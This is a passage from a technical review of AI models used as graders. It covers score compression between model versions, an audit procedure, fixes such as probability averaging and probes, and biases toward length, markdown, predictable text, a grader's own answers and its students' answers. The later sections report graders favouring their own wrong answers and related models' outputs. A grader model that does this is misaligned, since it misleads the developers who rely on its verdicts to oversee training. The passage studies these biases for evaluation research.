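| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 0.64 |

The larger Llama model tied slightly more often than the smaller one but was far better at ordering the pairs. The smaller model had the lowest tie rate in the table but ordered pairs barely better than guessing. In the Selene family, which was trained to grade, the larger model tied less often, and the two Qwen3 models hardly differed. These results don't suggest that size itself causes ties, or that avoiding ties makes a grader good. However, the labels came from GPT-4, so the last column measures agreement with another model and may favor graders with similar preferences.

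All of these graders bunched their scores. Girrbach and colleagues found that preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and the larger Selene model gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. The researchers attribute the high scores to grading each response alone and without a reference, which makes most responses look strong.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It tested more recent models as graders, 17 in all, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It reports that stronger and larger graders generally discriminated better, and that changes to the numerical scale affected them less.

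### Newer versions

To compare newer graders with the versions they replaced, Zhang and Yang collected 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, along with reviewers' soundness scores. They used 48 proposals as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and the other 300 as the main pool. They kept the proposals, the prompt and each version's weights fixed, so any change in the scores came from the change of grader or from random sampling.

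They measured discrimination as separation, the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors divided by the spread within each group. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.24 would correspond to an AUC of 0.57, 1.00 to 0.76 and 3.17 to 0.99. These figures are rough because each group had only 12 anchors. In a second test, three of the pairs scored 48 short Python programs, half of them with a planted bug.

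| Change of grader | Separation on proposals | Separation on code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.88 to 3.17 | 4.9 to 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 to 3.92 | 1.61 to 4.64 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 24B to 3.2 24B | 0.73 to 0.24 | 1.66 to 1.50 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 3.52 to 3.11 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 1.78 to 2.12 | not tested |

On proposals, separation rose in three of the five changes, fell slightly from a high level in another, and collapsed in the fifth. The DeepSeek change is to a more capable tier of the same generation, so it is closer to a comparison of size than of release date.

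Gemma's scores became more spread out. The old version had put all the anchors between 6 and 8. Gemma 4 gave much lower scores than the old version to the pool proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and higher scores to those they had rated highest. Its scores also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight graders.

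Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer graders are harsher. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more lenient than the models they replaced. They also tested whether differences in factual knowledge explained the disagreement between versions. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal barely reduced the disagreement, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect.

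Mistral-Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score, tied on 86% of pairs. If a developer had used the grader to select the top 30% of proposals, switching from the old version to the new one would have changed 59% of the selection. Some of that change was noise in the old version, since scoring the pool a second time with it changed 38% of the selection.

Zhang and Yang looked for where the information was lost. A software fault seemed unlikely, because every response had a readable score and an ordinary length. The model's written justifications were specific to each proposal and shared very few phrases. When asked to list defects without giving a score, the model listed an average of 8.75 for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the clean ones. These counts separated the two groups with a modest AUC of 0.65. The model's predecessor did worse, listing more defects in the clean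 proposals than in the flawed ones. So the model could still find differences between proposals, but it lost most of them when it had to turn its assessment into a number.

The prompt was part of the cause. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, made almost no difference on the anchors: one score made up 88% to 90% of the total at every setting. But when Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the most common score's share at the original temperature fell from 90% to 65%, and separation rose from 0.24 to 0.92. This made the new version usable as a grader again, though still somewhat worse than the old one, which reached 1.17 with the reworded prompt. With the code-review prompt, the new version's scores had never collapsed, and the most common one made up only 31% of the total.

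### What the bunching follows

Bunching looks like a regular side effect only when "more capable" means post-trained, and even then it was far from universal. The post-trained model was also usually the better grader. Larger models bunched their scores more than smaller ones in one family, about as much in others and less in Selene, and they generally discriminated as well as or better than the smaller models in their family. Some newer versions bunched more than their predecessors, and others bunched less.

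Short written reasoning narrowed the score distribution for each response. But the GPT-OSS graders wrote thousands of tokens before each score and still used the whole scale.

Particular combinations of training and prompt therefore explain the evidence better than capability does. Two Mistral versions of the same size differed sharply on one prompt but much less on a reworded one, which a general effect of capability would not explain. The original claim is still right that a more recent model can be a much worse grader on a task where the old one worked, and its release date and size don't help predict this.

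### Checking a new grader before using it

Since a collapse is hard to predict, a developer has to test for it. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new grader scores anything important. The developer chooses a few dozen outputs from the relevant field, including some known to be clean and some known to be flawed, and has both the old and new versions of the grader score each one several times with the real prompt. The developer then uses the scores to answer three questions in order.

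1. Has the new grader lost resolution? If one score makes up more than half of the total, or the separation between clean and flawed items is below 0.30, the developer should not use the grader.
2. Has the order of the outputs changed? If the two versions agree on the order less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, the developer should rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
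3. Has only the severity changed? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions at the pass mark, the developer should work out a conversion between their scores.

Answering the first question requires both tests. Mistral's separation of 0.24 was so close to the 0.30 threshold that it fell below it in only 51% of Zhang and Yang's repeated resamples of the anchors. The share of identical scores was far past its own threshold and gave a much more reliable warning. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, 16 to 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full verdict at least 94% of the time, as long as the sample kept the same balance of clean, flawed and ordinary items. For the GPT pair, whose 12.5% disagreement at the pass mark was close to the 10% threshold, smaller samples reproduced the full verdict only about 70% of the time.

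The second question may be too sensitive to be useful. In all four pairs with the necessary repeat scores, the versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, so the rule as written would always require rescoring. It would do so even for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where agreement between versions (0.85) was only slightly below each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92).

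Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing the Mistral results, then tried them on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. For both pairs, the audit correctly showed that resolution was intact and that scores needed converting. A full rescoring of 220 proposals supported this for GPT. The two versions gave different pass/fail results for 33% of the proposals, and a conversion fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%. Neither of these new graders had collapsed, so the audit has yet to detect a collapse that its designers didn't already know about. Because Mistral's problem depended on the task and the wording of the prompt, a passing result applies only to the prompt and kind of output that the developer tested.

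### Averaging over the probabilities

How to fix compressed scores depends on where the grader loses the differences between responses. If it loses them in greedy decoding, the developer can report the average of the score distribution instead of the most probable score. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods across models, prompts and datasets, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the graders scored without written reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

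Girrbach and colleagues found smaller gains on a wider set of ten benchmarks. Averaging raised Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 80% and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 74% to 80%, but it lowered Qwen3-14B from 74% to 64%. The probabilities Qwen3-14B assigned to the numerals were evidently a poor guide to its own assessment.

Averaging also helps little if the grader puts nearly all the probability on one numeral for every output. Mistral-Small 3.2 probably did this, since it kept giving the same score even at a high temperature.

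### Correcting for favourite numbers

Some graders prefer certain numerals whatever they are reading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this preference by asking the model for a random number. An unbiased model would choose every number on the scale equally often. If U(y) is that equal probability and P(y) is the probability that the model actually gives to the number y, the correction is

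B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

B(y) is negative for numbers the model gives often and positive for those it rarely gives. When the model grades, Asato and colleagues multiply B(y) by a strength that they tune on labelled examples. They add the result to the model's raw score for each numeral, then convert the adjusted scores into probabilities.

They tried this on five open models, with the grading instructions placed before the request for a random number. The average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for judging how similar two sentences are. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For grading chatbot responses, which is closest to how developers use graders in training, the average rose only from 0.130 to 0.138.

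A grader's scores can look more natural without tracking quality any better. Sato and colleagues tried a different correction, which reweights a grader's samples so that its scores follow the distribution of human scores. For Llama on English grammar corrections, this reduced the kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0, but the correlation with humans also fell, from 0.18 to 0.02. Scores can spread out for reasons unrelated to quality, so a developer should check any repair against labelled outputs and not just look at the histogram.

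### Changing the scale or the prompt

Changing the scale is the easiest fix, but its results are the least predictable. Sato and colleagues compared scales of 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100. On English-to-German translations, Gemma did better with 1 to 100 than with 0 to 9 (a correlation of 0.14 against 0.08). On English grammar corrections, Llama did best with 1 to 5 (0.25 against 0.18 for the other two). Qwen did best with 0 to 9 on both tasks. Sato and colleagues conclude that developers should tune the scale for each model and task, which again requires some labelled data.

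Kim and colleagues found that a grader's scores can depend on the scale it uses. They had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales, then converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On one set of difficult chat prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 100, and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48. With a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, over 80% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with under 10% for a scale of 0.74 to 15.74.

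These changes in the scores don't show that one scale orders the responses better than another. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the two GPT-OSS graders scored the solutions again with a scale of 0 to 7 and with a simple judgement of right or wrong. With scores averaged over 64 calls, all three prompts put the solutions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.9. But these graders weren't compressing their scores to begin with, and Mistral's recovery with a reworded prompt suggests that wording matters more for a grader that is.

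### Comparing outputs directly

Having the grader compare two outputs directly avoids the scale. In Landesberg's experiment, this cut GPT-5's ties from about 60% to 4%. Wang and colleagues also got their best RewardBench result for GPT-4o this way, with 90.5% when it chose between two responses and 88.0% using the averages of separate scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores were better, at 79.3% compared with 76.8% for its best comparative format. Wang and colleagues suggest that a grader must be quite capable to make use of two responses at once, which would make direct comparison best suited to strong graders.

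The drawback of comparing responses in pairs is the number of calls. Scoring 22 responses separately takes 22 calls, but comparing every pair takes 231, or 462 if the developer runs each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position.

### Reading internal signals

A developer with access to the model's weights can bypass the written score. Girrbach and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal activity just before it writes a score. For Qwen3-14B, a probe reached 78% on the pairwise benchmarks, compared with 64% from averaging the numeral probabilities, so the network held information that the average did not capture. Asking the model whether the response was good, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, also gave 78%.

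The "yes" method didn't improve results for every model, and for the larger Selene model it gave 74%, compared with 78% from ordinary scores. Most of the method's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but this doesn't harm the ordering if the developer keeps enough decimal places. Probes need training data in which one response is better than another, and their quality varied considerably between training runs. They were best at ranking the responses of 22 models when the training data came from the same collection as the test prompts.

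### Counting defects

Mistral-Small 3.2 loses most of the differences between proposals when it writes its score. With a grader like this, a developer could count the defects it lists instead, as Zhang and Yang did. Their count had an AUC of 0.65, which is clearly better than a score that is almost always the same, but it is still low and comes from only 24 proposals.

Counting defects also gives them all equal weight, so a missing citation lowers the score as much as a fatal error in the method. The model found eight defects in the average clean proposal. This suggests that it lists about as many as seem appropriate for a review, and that only a few of them reflect the quality of the work. Weighting defects by seriousness might help, but a developer who asks the same model for the weights is again asking it to turn an assessment into a number.

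## Do more capable graders favour fluent text and their own text?

A grader can use its whole scale and still rank outputs wrongly, because it rewards something other than quality. Researchers have concentrated on four features that a grader may reward:

- length
- polish, such as headings, bullet points or a certain tone
- predictability, meaning how easily the grader could have guessed each word from the words before it
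- authorship, when the grader wrote the text itself

The standard measure of predictability is perplexity. If a text has n tokens, and p is the probability the grader gives each token after reading the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

Lower perplexity means that a text is more predictable to the grader. The perplexity is 2 if the grader gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of 0.25.

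A model writes by choosing tokens it gives a high probability, so its own text is usually predictable to it. A grader that favours predictable text will therefore favour its own, even if it cannot recognise the text as its own.

These preferences lower discrimination only when the worse output has a feature the grader rewards, or the better output has one it penalises. Suppose a grader adds 2 points for length. It will score a long answer worth 6 above a short one worth 7, but if the long answer is the better one, the bonus only widens the gap. An experiment can therefore miss the problem if, for example, it lengthens only the better answers.

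### Length

Very small graders are easy to mislead with extra words. When Yang and colleagues added the same innocuous string of padding to responses in LLMBar, verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases. Reversing the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax graders'. These graders come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides size. Fixed padding is also probably easier to ignore than padding written for each response.

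Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested graders on 50 pairs of responses in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased grader should call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had opposite biases, though both were frontier models. Within the Gemini family, the more capable model had the larger bias, but 50 pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that gap.

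Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the longer response was complete and the shorter one was cut off. All five graders chose the complete response 88% to 100% of the time, so the graders that didn't reward padding weren't simply choosing the shorter response.

More recent graders seem to have moved towards disliking padding. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two graders from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed one feature of a prompt, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again. The difference is the excess due to the feature. Swapping the two answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 percentage points for the 2024 graders and at most 6 for the 2026 graders.

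GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 graders penalised them. The benchmark from which Lukassen and colleagues took most of their tests pads only the worse answer, so it cannot detect a bias against padding. When they padded the better answer instead, all five 2026 graders showed a clear bias against padding, although they were prompted to ignore length. It is debatable whether this is a fault, because the padding only repeats what the answer already says, and a human reader might also find a padded answer less clear.

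Ordinary long responses are a different test because the extra words may carry content. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares twelve graders with human annotators on the same pairs. Most graders favoured the longer response more than the annotators did.

### Polish

Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting than towards length. The graders compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings and lists. Their bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

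Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four graders 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five, which fits the idea that newer graders favour polish more. But five graders from four developers can't establish a trend, and the more capable Gemini model was hardly more biased than the cheaper one.

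RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models described in *AdaJudge* (2026), is a stronger test because it varies style and correctness separately. Each prompt has three good and three bad responses, and each group contains a concise response, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in markdown. A pair of one good and one bad response is easy if the good one has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the good one is plainer. A grader that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of pair, so the gap in performance between easy and hard pairs measures how much style sways it.

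LLMBar also tests whether graders favour surface appeal over substance, by pairing a better response with a worse one that contains attractive distractors. On this benchmark, Yang and colleagues' largest Qwen3 grader was more accurate than the smallest, but far less accurate than GLM-5.1, a model from a third developer, which was right 90.0% of the time.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted errors in answers and tested whether seven graders could still find the correct answer after a formal rewrite, or after padding had doubled the length of the flawed one. On the full set, most graders scored above 90% on most tests. On a harder subset of 245 pairs that at least one grader had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (89.7%, compared with 80.5% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5) and was the best at resisting polish, padding and changes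 of order.

But when the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time, 11.3 points behind Haiku. The seven graders' ranking by sensitivity to omissions was almost the reverse of their ranking by sensitivity to false facts (correlation −0.86). An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so a grader may be very good at spotting errors in polished text and still pass an answer that reads well because it leaves out an awkward qualification.

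Lukassen and colleagues tested graders on answers rewritten in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones, and found that tone affected the 2026 graders at least as much as the 2024 ones. Their accuracy figures show that the newer graders are not better everywhere. The first set of pairs below comes from real preference data, with changes such as the order of the answers, the names of the assistants and the citations. The second consists of mathematics and science answers, with changes to tone and length. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label.

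| Grader | Preference pairs, before and after changes | Mathematics and science pairs, before and after changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56%, 53% | 86%, 81% |
| GPT-4o | 65%, 64% | 99%, 87% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76%, 72% | 94%, 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80%, 74% | 97%, 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80%, 74% | 96%, 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72%, 69% | 97%, 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72%, 67% | 98%, 81% |

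On the preference pairs, all five 2026 graders beat both older graders, with or without the changes in tone and length. On the mathematics and science pairs, all five fell below GPT-4o after those changes, and GPT-6.1 Sol also fell below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

However, the labels for this second set are weak evidence of quality. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to each question. Both were meant to be correct, and the label records which one the model was asked to make clearer. Rewriting that answer in an angry tone could easily make it the less clear of the two, and Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgements of the rewrites could show whether this happened.

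### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that graders favour their own text because it is predictable to them. They used pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on. For each pair, they calculated how much more predictable one response was than the other, and compared the grader's choices with the human votes at each level of difference. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did.

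They then separated the pairs that included the grader's own response from those that didn't. For most of the graders, a given difference in perplexity had about the same effect in both groups. The graders also had lower perplexity on their own responses than on others', which would be enough to produce self-preference even if the graders didn't recognise their own writing.

This explanation remains untested for GPT-4, the most biased grader in the study, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other response, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.5%). In one example, where a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, to one that simply gave the list.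 Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may favour answers that follow their own policies about how to respond, which is a matter of style more than predictability.

Predictability also seems to explain part of the preference for related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that graders gave text from their own model family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for text from other families. Adding predictability to a statistical model of the verdicts reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a text could be both more predictable and better.

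Other results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the grader's preference at only −0.3 to −0.4, leaving more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The grader also favoured English over Chinese answers when the perplexity difference was the same.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared graders' own outputs with others' in the most predictable quarter of the texts. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for coding problems but 1.03 for health questions. On coding, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the grader correctly identified as its own.

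*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed only the label identifying a text's author to the grader. The scores changed even though the text was identical, so predictability can't explain the difference. Labels are easy to remove, though, and a grader in training would not normally see them.

### How much of the fluency claim stands

The evidence contradicts the general claim that more capable graders are easier to mislead with fluent text. Larger Qwen3 graders were better at rejecting attractive distractors. The 2026 graders no longer reward padding, and they agreed with human-style preference data more often than the 2024 graders did, even when irrelevant features changed. None of the perplexity results shows that more capable graders have a stronger preference for predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues found this preference in both sizes of Vicuna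 and in successive Llama generations, but reported no increase with capability.

Greater capability doesn't reliably remove these preferences, and a newer grader can replace one with another. Averaged over Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the share of wrong reactions beyond chance was 8.7% for GPT-4o and between 8.6% and 11.3% for the 2026 graders. Fewer of the newer graders' wrong reactions came from the order of the answers, and more came from a bias against padding. A correction designed for an old grader, such as a penalty on long answers, could therefore make a new one worse.

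### Preferring its own text

Early research on self-preference used graders that look weak by current standards. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles and compare their own summaries with those by other models and people. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

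Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing. With 500 training examples, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose in proportion to recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. This suggested that graders favour their own text because they recognise it. But the experiment had no independent measure of which summary was better, so some of the preference could have been correct.

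*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by using questions with checkable answers. The 11 graders came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). The graders saw each pair in both orders and gave a verdict without writing any reasoning first.

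Models that solved problems more accurately also graded answers more accurately. On pairs with exactly one right answer, the correlation between solving and grading accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code. Better solvers also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, but mostly because those answers were right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on one of these mathematics pairs, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. For the largest Qwen and Llama graders on knowledge and code, the figure was between 81% and 89%.

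When a grader's own answer was wrong and the other one was right, however, stronger graders were more likely to choose their own. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on knowledge questions, compared with 55% and 52% over all pairs. The trend was weaker for code.

A stronger grader can be more accurate overall even if it is more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is wrong, because fewer of its answers are wrong. Suppose two graders each judge 1,000 pairs that contain one of their own answers and exactly one right answer. The stronger grader's own answer is right in 900 pairs. It chooses its own answer in 95% of those pairs and in 86% of the other 100, so it judges 855 + 14 = 869 pairs correctly. The weaker grader's own answer is right in 500 pairs. It chooses its own answer in 70% of those pairs and in 50% of the other 500, so it judges 350 + 250 = 600 pairs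 correctly.

The stronger grader is far more accurate. But if "my answer is better" counts as accepting the grader's own answer, T − F is 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09 for the stronger grader and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 for the weaker one, giving AUCs of 0.545 and 0.60. The stronger grader is more accurate because its own answers are right more often, but its verdicts are a worse guide to which of them are wrong. Only the 86% comes from Chen and colleagues, but the example shows that a model can grade its own work with high accuracy and still discriminate poorly.

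Chen and colleagues found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. The 86% figure therefore applies to a grader that answers immediately, which is not how developers use the strongest graders today.

### Comparing with another model's mistake

A grader's wrong answers come disproportionately from questions that are hard for it. On such a question, it may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. It might then guess and choose its own wrong answer half the time, and an experiment like Chen and colleagues' would count each of those choices as self-preference. The same problem affects GPT-4's low agreement with people in Wataoka and colleagues' study.

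Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) introduced a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took the questions on which a grader had given the worse answer and replaced only that answer, using one from another model that was also worse than the alternative. If the grader favoured its own worse answer over the better one more strongly than it favoured the other model's, they counted the difference as self-preference.

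On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its own wrong answers as 54.1% likely, on average, to be the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions about 34%, so 20 points of the 54.1% were self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' wrong answers 5.1 points more, so it had difficulty with the questions but no self-preference.

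Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments in this way, using 37,448 pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference against the grader's own text. When they repeated Panickssery and colleagues' summarisation experiments, GPT-4 rated other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more favourably than its own.

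The self-preference that remains is nevertheless largest in some of the more capable graders. These are the differences, in percentage points, on Chen and colleagues' three tasks:

| Grader | Mathematics | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
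| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

On knowledge questions, self-preference rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen family. It also rose from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size. On mathematics, no Llama grader showed self-preference. The strongest graders make few mistakes, so their samples are small. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers to compare on mathematics and 50 on knowledge. But these results are better evidence of a link between self-preference and capability than the original figures, because they account for question difficulty.

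The control can change the explanation for a bad verdict from self-preference to the grader's inability to solve the problem, but the wrong answer still passes. A developer who switches to another company's grader will remove the self-preference, but the problems will still be too hard unless the new grader can solve ones that the old grader couldn't.

With the control applied, Roytburg and colleagues also found weaker evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. It did so in some cases but increased self-preference in others, particularly for Qwen graders and on knowledge questions.

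Results from other kinds of task are mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 graders on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine favoured the other text and three were close to neutral. Soumik reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues found no strong correlation between this bias and capability.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all the answers. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other graders did. These included two Qwen models whose answers came last overall, so self-preference isn't confined to models with good answers. However, the study compares graders only with each other and doesn't control for questions that a grader can't judge.

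Style seems to account for a good part of whatever self-preference is real. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Davidson and colleagues reduced this preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in the same style.

### Policies trained on a related model's text

A grader may also favour text by a model trained on the grader's outputs. Developers often train a policy on responses written by a stronger model, then use that model or a related one as the grader. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates the policy's scores.

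They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from base models so that earlier post-training on other models' text wouldn't interfere. They compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on two chat benchmarks, using the three models that wrote the answers as graders.

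Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o grades, and 40% when Gemini grades. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The preference leakage score averages this excess across the two teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so graders don't always favour their own students.

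With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell as the relationship between the grader and the source of the training data became more distant:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the grader's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Developers who check only whether the grader and the immediate teacher are the same could miss this effect, because an extra generation of training hardly reduced it in the second row.

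The score also depended on how the students learned from the teacher. Fine-tuning directly on the teacher's responses gave the 23.6%. Training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of responses gave 5.2%, and putting a few of the teacher's responses in the prompt, with no training, gave −2.7%. Smaller students also produced higher scores, perhaps because they learned the teacher's style more readily than its substance.

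The graders did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing or worse. Yet a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had influenced their students' responses in detectable ways. Much of this influence was on style and formatting. For GPT-4o and Gemini, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits reduced it to 9.8%, and changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and other questions with definite answers, and higher for writing and programming.

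These scores show that each grader favours its own students more than the other grader does, but not which grader is more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* compares model families better because it has human labels. For each grader, it measures how much more the grader favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated graders. The result was positive for most pairs of grader and related model.

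A developer who must use a related grader can correct some of this bias with labelled examples. Li and colleagues collected pairs of responses that humans had voted on, with one response in each pair coming from a student of GPT-4. They measured bias as how often the grader wrongly chose the student's response minus how often it wrongly rejected it. The bias was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a prompt designed to reduce it, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the grader's outputs using a separate set of labelled examples reduced it to 7.3.

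## Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

A developer can remove self-preference by using another company's model as the grader. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, the new grader will accept it regardless of who wrote the text. The damage depends on how many errors the models share, and according to the opposing claim, they share more as they improve.

### Agreement beyond chance

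Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Measures of shared errors therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

κ is 0 if two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. If the two models above matched on 91% of questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

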